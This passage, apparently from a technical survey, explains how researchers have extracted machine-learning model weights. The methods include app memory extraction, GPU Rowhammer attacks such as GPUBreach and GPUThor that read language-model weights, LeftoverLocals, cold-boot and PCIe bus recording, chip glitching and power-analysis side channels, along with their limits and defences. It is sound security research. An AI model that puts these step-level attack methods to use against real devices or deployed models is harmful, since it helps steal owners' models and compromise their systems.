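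BTD, REDLC and NeuroDeX were all tested on well-known models and standard compilers. Liu and colleagues leave obfuscated programs for future work, so their results apply to models that developers compiled for speed, not to those they also tried to hide. BTD does not work on code for graphics processors or other accelerators, partly because the necessary analysis tools are lacking.

### How much work extraction takes

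Reviews from 2024 and 2026 are more cautious about these attacks than the papers that introduced them. Nayan and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on newer apps. Ruimin Sun, who helped develop the program, also co-wrote the review, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the results.

They collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023, which extends beyond the period of the surveys described earlier, and found about 3,000 distinct models. Only 27 of these were encrypted and in one of the two formats they considered suitable for ModelXtractor. They tried 10 of the 27, chosen at random, and obtained no complete, usable models.

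Some apps resisted instrumentation. Others never started the machine learning feature, or required a foreign phone number or a local bank account. It was also hard to tell where a model began and ended in memory. Nayan and colleagues conclude that this kind of extraction is only partly automatic, does not scale, and depends on some "luck" in getting the app to load its model.

Ten models are too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference from the earlier result is understandable. Sun and colleagues prioritized apps whose models looked easy to extract and allowed two hours for each. A camera app that loaded its model immediately took less than an hour, while a lending app that required registration could take several hours. They also missed 11 models in apps where they had started the machine learning feature.

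In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues distinguish between reaching a model, which anyone with the app can do, and recovering it in a complete and reusable form. They consider theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption or an unusual framework. The growing variety of frameworks supports this view, since a tool that recognises only a few common formats will miss many models. Nayan and colleagues found that only about 7 per cent of the models in their collection were pure TensorFlow, and that newer frameworks were becoming more common.

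Tsiatsikas and colleagues also report that memory extraction often works in a test environment but fails on real apps. They base this on the review by Nayan and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

Later tools have removed some of the manual work. AdvDroid (2022) analyses an app's code to find the sequence of taps that leads to its model, automatically starts the feature that uses the model and copies the model from memory. It focuses on image classification and object detection, and Nayan and colleagues could not test it because its code is not public. DeMistify does not have to work out the taps or the file format, but it leaves the parameters inside the app.

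The reviewers' objections apply most strongly to the idea that someone could extract every protected model in an app store. They matter less for a competitor who wants one model and can spend weeks on a single app. Sun and colleagues estimated that stealing a face recognition model instead of developing it would save about $772,000, including $725,000 for a year's pay for five engineers.

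## Demonstrated flaws that let one program read another program's model

A device's owner can inspect a program's memory, but another program on the device, or another user of a shared workstation, normally cannot, because the hardware and operating system keep programs apart. Researchers have broken this separation in several ways. One attack read all the weights of language models from a graphics card. Another obtained only about 80 megabytes of a language model's weights, and a third obtained only some of the bits of an image classifier's weights. These laboratory demonstrations prove that the attacks work on particular hardware with particular software versions, but they are not evidence that the attacks work on most devices or that criminals use them.

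### How a computer keeps programs apart

A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor uses a page table to translate into the physical addresses of the memory chips. Memory is divided into pages, often 4 kilobytes each. For each page that a program may use, its page table holds the physical page number and some permissions. Each program has its own page table, which only the kernel, the core of the operating system, may change.

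Suppose the doorbell program stores its four weights (50, 127, −73 and 30) in physical page 6, and an attacker's program has physical page 2. Each program calls its own page "page 0". When the doorbell program reads page 0, the processor finds a 6 in that program's table and returns the weights. When the attacker's program reads page 0, it gets the contents of page 2. None of its virtual addresses leads to page 6, so it cannot request the weights.

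This works only if the page table entries are correct. In binary, 2 (0010) and 6 (0110) differ by one bit, so a single wrong bit in the attacker's page table would give the attacker access to the doorbell's page.

A separate graphics card has its own memory and its own page tables, which the card's driver fills in. On NVIDIA cards, these tables are in the same memory chips as the programs' data.

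Accelerators can also read and write the computer's main memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables. To protect main memory from faulty or malicious devices, many computers have an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which lists the pages each device may access and blocks access to the rest. The IOMMU does not protect the memory on the graphics card, and it normally treats the card as one device even when several programs are using it.

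### GPUBreach: reading a graphics card's whole memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. This is usually harmless because the chip regularly refreshes every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. The Rowhammer flaw lets a program flip bits in a neighbouring row, even one it has no permission to use, by accessing a row so rapidly that the neighbour's cells lose their charge before the next refresh. Newer chips try to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers can get around this defence by accessing many decoy rows as well.

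*GPUHammer* (2025) described the first such attack on an NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud providers. The attack could flip bits in another program's model and make it less accurate, but could not read the model.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses bit flips on the same card to read memory. The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the card. The attack flips a bit in the attacker's own page table so that one entry points to a different physical page, just as 2 became 6 in the example.

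Redirecting one page-table entry exposes only one page, and the attacker cannot freely choose which. GPUBreach therefore arranges for the entry to point to another page table. The attacker's program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data and point its entries at any page in the GPU's memory, without further bit flips.

The attacker needs page tables next to memory rows it can hammer, but NVIDIA's driver first puts them in an area far from the programs' data. Lin and colleagues found that once this area is full, the driver puts new tables among the data. An ordinary program can tell when the driver has created a table by noticing a short delay.

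They tested six of the card's memory banks, which are sections of a memory chip with their own rows, and found 34 bit flips. Nine of these were in a suitable part of a page-table entry. The search took three and a half hours per bank, or 21 hours in all. That is 2.3 hours per usable flip, although the paper reports about three. An attacker has to do this search on the victim's card, but needs only one usable flip. The takeover then took 17 seconds on average. The step that redirects the entry succeeded in 44 per cent of 50 attempts, so the program usually had to repeat it.

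An appendix to the paper describes how GPUBreach stole the weights of a language model that another program was running on the same card. It copied all 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 16 gigabytes, in about a minute and a half. The researchers did this for 11 models from four public families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma.

They used the copied weights only to identify each model's family. For each layer, they calculated simple statistics, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared these with the statistics of known models. Every model matched its own family best, but the margin was sometimes small. On a scale where values closer to 1 mean greater similarity, the original Mistral model and its two variants each scored 1.00 against the Mistral reference and 0.94 against the Llama 2 reference.

 

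GPUBreach copies the stored numbers directly, so it recovers the parameters exactly. But Lin and colleagues left rebuilding a working model from them to future work. They also knew where each layer began because they had studied the public models in test runs. A thief would have the same advantage with a company's private adaptation of a public model, but would have to work out the layout of an unfamiliar model.

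Weights are easier to steal than most secrets because they stay in memory as long as the model is running. The researchers also tried to steal cryptographic keys that were on the card for about 0.6 milliseconds, and succeeded in only 44 of 1,000 attempts.

GPUBreach can also spread from the card to the rest of the computer. A compromised card can reach all of main memory unless an IOMMU restricts it to the areas that the driver shares with it. But the driver used the data in those areas without checking it. By altering that data, the researchers made the driver overwrite kernel memory and gained root access, which lets an attacker read any program's files and memory, including models that run on the ordinary processor. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, as saying that an IOMMU "is not enough". Better checks in the driver would block this step, but the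 attacker could still read the card's own memory.

The peer reviewers noted that the researchers had carried out the full attack on only one graphics card. The researchers observed no bit flips on two others, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, so they had to simulate the flips to test the attack on the main computer.

The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, where it states that several generations of its cards may be affected. NVIDIA mainly recommends turning on error-correcting memory.

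### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that reveal when data has changed. The A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit, or detect but not correct two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the card changes the wrong bit and continues using bad data.

GPUBreach works only with ECC turned off. This condition is realistic because ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

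The same laboratory then produced an attack that works with ECC on. Earlier attacks accessed the decoy rows as often as the rows that cause the damage. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the damaging rows, accessing each up to 6.6 times as often as before. To do this, the researchers had to stop the card from merging repeated requests and find out when the memory chips apply their defence against Rowhammer.

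The table shows their results with ECC off. The times include both the search for a usable bit flip and the takeover.

| Card | Bit flips per gigabyte with GPUThor | Attack time with GPUHammer's method | Attack time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

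The paper mainly claims that GPUThor causes 500 to 23,500 times more bit flips than earlier attacks. This range compares GPUThor's results on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, with earlier attacks' results on the A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor causes about 150 to 7,200 times more flips, which is still enough to cut the search from most of a day to under a minute.

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. The researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because they were renting the other cards. They caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks. Of these, 26 double errors and the triple error could be used to redirect a page-table entry.

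A double error makes the card stop every program, but only after about 10 milliseconds. Until then, the attacker's program can still use the redirected entry. This was long enough to gain root access on a computer without an active IOMMU, but it would be too short to copy a large model. At the fastest rate measured for GPUBreach, an attacker could copy about 200 megabytes in 10 milliseconds. However, root access outlasts the crash, so the attacker could read the model elsewhere on the computer or after it restarts.

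The triple error did not stop any programs and gave the researchers root access even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. This shows that ECC does not make the A6000 safe, but one triple error in one card is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find another.

GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the researchers tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type common in data centres. They told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

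Neither study tested phones, which use a different type of memory. However, *GPUBreach* cites two older Rowhammer attacks on phones, Drammer (2016) and Grand Pwning Unit (2018), the second of which used the phone's graphics processor. Neither attack was an attempt to steal a model.

### Accelerators that cannot tell programs apart

GPUBreach has to corrupt a page table to get around the separation between programs. Some smaller accelerators have no such separation. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) looked for confused-deputy attacks, in which a program gets a more privileged component to do something the program itself is not allowed to do. They examined seven accelerators for embedded devices, made by Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip.

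Here, the accelerator is the deputy. The operating system stops an app from reading another app's memory, but the app can send the accelerator a command that contains a memory address. If the accelerator has access to that address and cannot check whether the app does, it carries out the command.

Danduri, in slides also titled *Speed Kills*, traces the problem to the page tables. The main processor has a separate table for each program, but the neural processing unit in the slides has one set for all programs and no record of which program sent which command. Vendors chose this design for speed, because it lets apps pass work to the unit with little involvement from the kernel. With this design, protecting the kernel's memory would still leave programs exposed to one another.

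Danduri and Machiry found the attack feasible on six of the seven accelerators. They estimate that this affects more than 128 chip designs and 100 million devices. These figures measure how widespread the hardware is, not how many devices have been attacked. An attacker would first need to run a program on the device, which is easier on a general-purpose computer than on a locked camera.

The study's abstract does not report that a model was stolen. Theft seems possible in principle, since an accelerator must be able to access the weights of every model it runs. An attacker would still have to find the weights in memory and get the accelerator to copy them somewhere the attacker can read. The vendors have acknowledged the findings. Danduri and Machiry propose checking addresses when the accelerator uses them. In a simulation, these checks slowed the accelerator by about 15 per cent.

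Google's June 2026 security bulletin lists two flaws in its EdgeTPU accelerator, one rated High and the other Critical. CertiK, the security company that found them, describes them in *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model*. The ratings reflect the danger to the whole system and are not evidence that either flaw exposes a model's weights.

### LeftoverLocals: data that earlier programs left behind

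Graphics processors also have small, fast areas of local memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes for each group of processing units. Programs use this memory to store numbers they need repeatedly, including weights. Different programs use the same local memory in turn, so it has to be cleared between uses to keep each program's data private.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that many graphics processors did not reliably clear their memory between programs. A program could read the data the previous one had left there, using fewer than ten lines of code and no special permissions. They tested 11 devices and found leaks on hardware from three vendors. The table shows the situation in early 2024.

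| Vendor | Test result | Response by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leaks on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and a MacBook Air with an M2 chip | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; the iPad seemed to be fixed, but the MacBook still leaked |
| AMD | Leaks on two graphics cards and one integrated graphics processor | Still investigating possible fixes |
| Qualcomm | Leaks on two phones | Firmware fix for some devices |
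| Imagination | No leak on the test device, but Google found leaks on others | Fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm and Intel | No confirmed leaks | NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected |

The largest leaks came from an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which exposed about 5.5 megabytes each time the attacker's program ran. This added up to 181 megabytes while a language model with 7 billion parameters answered one query. About 80 megabytes of that were weights, and much of the rest was data passing between the layers.

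The model's seven billion parameters, stored at 5 bits each, take up about 4.4 gigabytes, so the leaked weights were less than 2 per cent of the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf judged this enough to recognise a public model, but not to reconstruct one.

Once the attacker had recognised the model, they could download its public weights and eavesdrop by capturing only the 4-kilobyte input to the last layer. Combining this input with the weights produced the next word fragment of the chatbot's answer. The researchers recovered most of the text this way, though some fragments were missing, repeated or incorrect. For this demonstration, they had replaced part of the software that ran the model with their own version, which used local memory in a more typical way.

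The attack was harder on phones because the researchers could not run the attacking app in the background. It worked only when both apps were on screen or the user switched quickly between them. Web pages could not use the flaw because browsers clear this memory themselves.

### DeepSteal: learning some bits of each weight

LeftoverLocals exposed a small share of the weights in full, while *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) obtained some of the bits of nearly every weight. Like GPUBreach, *DeepSteal* used Rowhammer, but it flipped bits only in the attacker's own memory.

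The attack works because a weak cell's neighbours influence whether it flips. Suppose the attacker has a weak cell that contains a 0. The attacker puts a 1 in the cell above it and gets the victim's program to store a bit of a weight in the cell below. Hammering then turns the 0 into a 1 only if both neighbours are 1. If the cell flips, the weight's bit is 1, and otherwise it is probably 0.

Even one bit can narrow down a weight considerably. The doorbell's weight of −73 is 10110111 in binary. The first bit shows that the weight is negative, so it lies between −128 and −1. The second bit narrows this to between −128 and −65. The last bit alone would show only whether the number is odd or even, so DeepSteal uses the lower bits of a weight only if it also knows all the higher ones.

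The attacker then trains a substitute model that fits the leaked bits. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed. Those with only some bits known must remain within the range that these bits allow, and training also pulls them towards the middle of that range. It does this by minimising

prediction error + λ × (distance of the weights from the middle of their ranges)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. For −73 with two known bits, the middle of the range is −96.5. Training adjusts the weights with no useful bits freely. In the last rounds, it drops the restrictions on the partly known weights too.

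Rakin and colleagues tested the bit-reading method on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. After about 4,000 rounds of the attack, they had recovered the first bit of more than 90 per cent of the weights in almost every layer. They had recovered all eight bits of 55 to 63 per cent of the weights.

They trained substitutes for this type of network on 4,096 labelled pictures, about 8 per cent of the original training data. The substitutes correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Pictures altered to fool a substitute also reduced the original's accuracy to 1 or 2 per cent, about as low as an attacker with the complete original could achieve.

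These results are for functional copies of the model, not exact ones, and they depend on strong assumptions. The attacker already knew the architecture, had some of the training data, and could run a program that was on the same computer as the victim and shared a software library with it. The victim also had to keep using the model for thousands of rounds.

The test computer had an Intel Haswell processor and DDR3 memory, both already old in 2021. Researchers have since flipped bits in DDR5 memory too, according to *GPUBreach*, so newer chips have not eliminated Rowhammer. But causing a flip is easier than using it to read millions of chosen bits, and DeepSteal's recovery rates come only from the DDR3 machine.

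## Taking the hardware apart: reading models from storage, memory chips and buses

Someone with physical access to a device may not need a software flaw to read its model. They can unsolder the storage chip, cool the memory so it keeps its contents, or record the signals between chips. In laboratory tests, these methods recovered complete models with few or no errors. Results from commercial products are more mixed. Researchers obtained the files of a home camera's person detector, but those who broke into Tesla's driving computer reported getting code and keys, not decrypted weights.

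### Reading the storage

A microcontroller, the small low-power computer in many sensors and appliances, often has no separate model file. With the common runtime TensorFlow Lite Micro, the program in flash storage includes the weights, a description of the layers and the code that runs them, as *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) explains. Anyone who can read the flash has all the parameters but still has to find them in the program. If the developer compiled the model into machine code, finding them takes a decompiler, such as the one for edge devices that Wu, Zou and colleagues present in *NeuroScope*.

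An attacker who cannot read the flash can still query the model. In *Breaking TinyML* (2026), researchers replaced the camera on three commercial boards with a second microcontroller, which sent pictures to the boards and read the predicted labels from their output pins. The original camera delivers at most 30 pictures per second, and at that rate 100,000 queries take about 56 minutes. This method can produce only a functional copy.

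The best-documented case of a shipped product is the Wyze Cam, a cheap home security camera. In *AI'll Be Watching You* (2024), Tracey, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer examined three versions. They took control of an older camera with a public tool and found a folder of ten files for detecting people, none of them an ordinary model file. The model was a large block of data inside a program library, and its name suggested person detection. The library's loading function could load a model from memory instead of from a file, which confirmed that the block was the model.

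The researchers then worked out the format and wrote a script that lists the model's layers. The model takes colour pictures of 448 by 256 pixels. Two readable settings files listed its five classes (person, vehicle, pet, package and face) and the confidence thresholds for each.

The camera downloads these files from Wyze's servers by sending public details such as its product model and firmware version. The researchers sent the same requests and received the files for two versions of the camera, so they did not need to open the camera to get them.

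They therefore had the complete stored model, including every parameter, but the first part of their report does not describe a copy running outside the camera. The newer camera's model needs a particular accelerator chip, which their emulator could not emulate. Their own test program ran on the camera but drew boxes in the wrong places, so they fed pictures to the camera's existing software instead.

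The researchers also unsoldered the flash chip of the Wyze Cam V3 Pro and copied its contents with a chip reader. The chip held six model files that were missing from the firmware on Wyze's website. The file names refer to faces, people, vehicles and apparently number plates. The camera worked normally after the researchers deleted these files, so Wyze had shipped models that the product did not use. Wyze has since fixed the software flaw that gave the researchers control of the two newest cameras, but software updates cannot prevent someone from unsoldering the chip.

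### Memory that outlasts the power

Encrypting the storage does not protect a model that the device has already loaded into main memory. This memory holds bits as electric charges, which take a little while to drain after the power goes off. Cold slows the loss, so the data can last for minutes. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker chills the memory, restarts the device with their own software and copies the data left behind. If the memory chip is removable, the attacker can move it to another computer instead (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*).

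In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) tried this on a system with Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator that plugs into a small computer. A Raspberry Pi decrypted the model before passing it to the stick, so they read the Pi's memory instead of attacking the accelerator. They cooled the memory with an air duster and put the cost of the attack at less than $10.

The attack recovered 99.96 per cent of the memory's contents at −30 °C, 99 per cent at −20 °C and 62 per cent at −10 °C. The paper also reports that about 2.7 in every million 1 bits had decayed to 0, and 0.09 in every million 0 bits had become 1. It gives the share of damaged weights as 0.04 per cent, but those rates would damage fewer than 0.01 per cent of 32-bit weights. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote did not help, because the same cells tended to fail each time.

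The architecture was easy to repair. Intel's software stores it as structured text, in which every opening tag needs a closing tag, so a syntax checker and a dictionary could correct the damaged characters. This worked in all 100 attempts on each of six models.

The architecture shows how many weights to expect. The researchers searched the memory for that many consecutive numbers that did not form valid text and were mostly between −5 and 5. Some errors were obvious. For example, a single wrong bit can turn the doorbell's weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would ruin the score. The researchers halved such numbers until they fell within the range, which in this example gives 4. The model works again, but the weight is still wrong. This method misses smaller errors, such as 0.75 instead of 0.5.

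The six models were small image classifiers, and the copies lost at most 0.5 per cent of the originals' accuracy. For one model, about 98 per cent of the pictures altered to fool the original also fooled the copy.

Poorer cooling produces much worse copies. Earlier cold-boot research found that up to 1 per cent of bits storing a one decayed, and at that rate the copies lost as much as 70 per cent of their accuracy. Won and colleagues repaired them by distillation, training each damaged copy on the original's outputs. With a tenth of the original training pictures, three of the copies came within 4 to 7 per cent of the original's accuracy. Models with the same architectures trained from scratch on those pictures fell short by 34 to 36 per cent, so even badly damaged weights were useful. But distillation moves the weights away from their original values, so the result is only a functional copy.

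### Recording the traffic to a graphics card

A desktop computer sends a model to its graphics card over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded this traffic with a protocol analyser, a professional instrument placed between the processor and the card. They were concerned that when a company licenses a private model and installs it on a customer's hardware, an employee of the customer could copy the model to avoid paying the yearly fee.

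The parameters cross the connection unencrypted, but the recording is not a usable model because the card requests data in many pieces, and the replies can arrive split up or in a different order. For example, one packet might contain 50 and 127, the weights of the doorbell's first neuron, and the next −73 and 30. If the attacker reads them in the wrong order, each neuron gets the other's weights, and the score changes from 0.756 to −0.920. However, the requests are in the right order, and each reply carries the same tag as its request. The researchers used these tags to join and sort the pieces.

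The researchers also had to separate the model from the rest of the traffic. Classifying one handwritten digit produced about 1.08 million packets on one card, of which only about 20,000 were useful. NVIDIA does not document its command format, and the traffic does not include layer names, so they first ran models they already knew and noted which small program the card used for each type of layer.

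The programs recorded from the target model revealed its layer types, and the memory addresses they read and wrote showed how the layers were connected. The address of each layer's weights identified the packets that had delivered those weights.

The attack recovered three image classifiers, with 0.3 to 15 million parameters, on three NVIDIA cards. Recording the model while it processed one picture was enough, and reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes, not counting the earlier work on the command format. The researchers ran each copy on 10,000 test pictures, and the copies scored 98.25, 93.59 and 91.45 per cent, the same as the originals.

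The attack copied the parameters from the traffic instead of estimating them, and Zhu and colleagues report that the copied parameters matched the originals. Equal accuracy alone does not prove an exact match. The copied models lacked only the dropout layers, which have no effect after training.

The analyser could store only 4 gigabytes in each direction, slightly too little to capture an image classifier of about 500 megabytes, because the card and computer exchange so much other data. Analysers with eight times the memory already existed. The method also requires an exposed connection. A phone's accelerator is usually on the same chip as its processor, with no PCIe cable or slot between them. The researchers expected that they could adapt their method to phones but did not test it.

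### Glitching Tesla's driving computer

Many devices use secure boot to stop an attacker from starting them with unauthorized software. Permanent code in the chip checks that the manufacturer signed the first program, which then checks the next one, and so on. Voltage glitching briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage, which at the right moment can make the chip accept software it should reject.

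In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin announced that they had taken control of Tesla's Autopilot computer this way. They bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. The abstract of their talk, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, says they could extract program code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the computer to Tesla. It also says the computer's security protects Autopilot's machine learning models, but does not say that the researchers obtained them.

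The team later attacked the next version of the computer, HW4, and found no new protection against glitching. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that 292 of 60,083 attempts on a single chip succeeded. At 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds. The tools are cheap, but finding the right timing and modifying the board required considerable skill.

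An attacker who controls HW4 does not immediately get the weights, because the computer downloads them encrypted and decrypts them only in its neural processing unit's secure memory. But another processor on the chip has the decrypted key in its own memory, and the slides list this key among the data that an attacker can extract. Someone with both the key and the encrypted download should be able to decrypt the weights outside the car. However, the slides show no decrypted weights, so the public evidence covers only the extraction of the key.

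Some of the chip's most important keys seemed to be safe. The researchers recommend keeping keys in hardware slots where possible, so software can use a key without being able to read it.

### Test and debug connections

Chips also have debug ports, which let engineers pause the processor and inspect its memory during development and manufacturing. If the manufacturer leaves a port open, someone who buys the device can do the same with a suitable adapter.

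A scan chain is used to test a chip's circuits. In test mode, it links the chip's registers, which hold intermediate results, into a line so that a tester can shift their contents out one bit at a time. Potluri and Aysu (2021), in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, showed that access to the outputs of a model's nonlinear layers, such as ReLU, is enough to steal the model. Their method makes small changes to the input and measures the effect.

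In the doorbell network, the first neuron outputs 1.016 for brightness 0.4 and motion 0.8. Raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the output by 0.005, to 1.021, so the neuron's weight for brightness is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. Without the scan chain, the attacker would see only the final score, which mixes the effects of both neurons.

*Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*, a follow-up paper by Jiang, Potluri and Ho, describes the 2021 attack as several orders of magnitude better than purely mathematical extraction in both accuracy and number of queries. But an attacker needs a chip whose test mode still works after it leaves the factory.

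Even when these ports are closed, a specialist laboratory can read the inside of a chip by removing the packaging and placing tiny probes on the top metal layers. Lee and colleagues consider this a particular danger for accelerators that store weights permanently on the chip, because the weights remain stored while the attacker removes the packaging with the power off.

### Encryption, secure boot and their gaps

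Memory encryption is the most direct defense against cold-boot attacks and bus recording. The chip encrypts data before writing it to external memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that never leaves the chip. Someone who freezes the memory or records the bus gets only encrypted data. The chip can also store a cryptographic hash with each block to detect tampering.

Each protection covers only some of the routes:

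| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Reading the storage chip | The decrypted model in memory, and any key the attacker can find |
| Secure boot | Starting the device with the attacker's software | Bus traffic, removable memory chips and checks that a glitch can disrupt |
| Clearing memory at start-up | Copying old data after a restart | Memory that the attacker moves to another computer |
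| Encrypted memory | Reading memory chips or the memory bus | The addresses and timing of transfers |
| Encrypted PCIe traffic | The Hermes attack | The model at either end of the connection |
| Disabled debug and test ports | Reading memory or registers through those ports | Storage, memory chips and buses |

Cheap devices lack some of these protections mainly because of cost. Running a model moves large amounts of data, so a fast accelerator may need several encryption circuits working in parallel, which take up chip area and use energy. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that cameras, drones and sensors are often physically accessible, and that many are built cheaply with little resistance to tampering.

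When Won and colleagues told Intel about their cold-boot attack, Intel recommended running the model in a trusted execution environment, but the small computers used with the accelerator do not always have one. Encrypting PCIe traffic also lacked hardware support in 2020, because ordinary graphics cards had no circuits to decrypt it.

Some inexpensive products now include a separate security chip. Xiaomi's recent cameras use one to protect sensitive data and communications, according to *Black Box Probing* by the security company Quarkslab. Quarkslab could still record the chip's communications and copy the camera's flash storage, although it was not looking for models.

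Even when memory is encrypted, an observer can work out a model's layers from the pattern of transfers, because each layer reads what the previous one wrote. Designers can shuffle the transfers or add dummy ones to mislead the observer. Oblivious RAM, a stronger technique, hides the pattern completely but makes memory access much slower. Designers can also put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no external memory bus to probe.

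## Measuring power, radiation and timing to infer parameters

A chip can encrypt its storage, memory and external connections, but it still has to multiply by the decrypted weights. The current it draws during the multiplication, and the radiation this current produces, depend slightly on the numbers being multiplied. With enough recordings of these signals, researchers have calculated individual weights. They have done this for small networks on microcontrollers, the first layers of image classifiers on small graphics processors and, in one case, a single weight of a language model from a metre away. None of these experiments recovered a complete model from a commercial product.

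### Why power use depends on the data

Switching a wire from 0 to 1 takes a small electric charge, so a chip draws more current when more bits change. The changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

Attackers predict the strength of the signal from either the Hamming weight of a number, which is how many of its bits are 1, or the Hamming distance between two numbers, which is how many of their bits differ. For example, 6 is 0110 in binary and 9 is 1001, so both have a Hamming weight of 2 and the distance between them is 4.

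Whether Hamming weight or Hamming distance gives the better prediction depends on the circuit. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) attacked microcontrollers that set every line of the data bus to 0 before each transfer, so the number of lines that change equals the Hamming weight of the new value. When a processor overwrites an intermediate result in a register, the Hamming distance between the old and new values usually fits better.

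### Correlation power analysis, step by step

One trace, a recording of the signal during one run of the model, is rarely enough, because everything else on the chip adds noise. Correlation power analysis (CPA) combines many traces:

1. The attacker runs the model on known inputs and records a trace for each.
2. The attacker picks a candidate value for one weight and multiplies it by each input.
3. The Hamming weights of these products, or their Hamming distances from the previous values, are the predicted leakage.
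4. The attacker calculates how closely the predictions match the traces at the moment of the multiplication, and repeats this for every candidate.
5. The best candidate becomes the recovered weight, and the attacker uses it to work out the next one.

The measure in step 4 is the correlation coefficient:

ρ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for input i, tᵢ is the measurement, and p̄ and t̄ are their averages. A result of 1 means the predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The attacker doesn't need to know how much current one bit draws, because units and constant background don't affect the result.

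Suppose the true weight is 3, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the measurements have no noise. Each cell shows the product and its Hamming weight.

| Weight | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 3: 2 | 6: 2 | 9: 2 | 15: 4 | 1 |
| Candidate 5 | 5: 2 | 10: 2 | 15: 4 | 25: 3 | 0.17 |
| Candidate 6 | 6: 2 | 12: 2 | 18: 2 | 30: 4 | 1 |

For candidate 5, the top of the formula is 0.5 and the bottom is √(2.75 × 3), or about 2.87, which gives 0.17, so the attacker can reject it. Candidate 6 matches as well as the true weight, and more inputs would not distinguish the two, because doubling a binary number moves its bits one place left without changing how many are 1.

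The attacker can break the tie by looking at a later step, when the chip adds the product to a running sum. If the sum was 1 beforehand, a weight of 3 produces 4, 7, 10 and 16, with Hamming weights of 1, 3, 2 and 1. A weight of 6 produces 7, 13, 19 and 31, with Hamming weights of 3, 3, 3 and 5. The correlation for candidate 6 then drops to −0.52. But the attacker has to know the earlier sum, so a mistake in one weight can cause a mistake in the next.

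Noise can push even the correct candidate's correlation, ρ, close to zero. The number of traces needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², so a correlation one-tenth as strong takes about a hundred times as many traces.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Batina and colleagues presented the final version of their attack, CSI NN, in 2019. They ran small networks on an 8-bit microcontroller and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, with a probe close to the chip. They opened the 8-bit microcontroller's package to get a better signal.

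The weights were 32-bit decimal numbers. The researchers assumed that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and tried values in steps of 0.01. They used 1,000 traces per test on the 8-bit chip and 2,000 on the Cortex-M3. In one test, they recovered 0.890625 instead of 0.89, an error that hardly affects a neural network.

The researchers also recovered the architecture from the same traces. They could count the neurons by eye because multiplications and activation functions such as ReLU produce different patterns. ReLU took about 6 microseconds, tanh about 185, sigmoid about 189, and softmax about 814. To find where a layer ended, they tested whether the next neuron's multiplications correlated better with the current layer's inputs or with the outputs of neurons they had already recovered.

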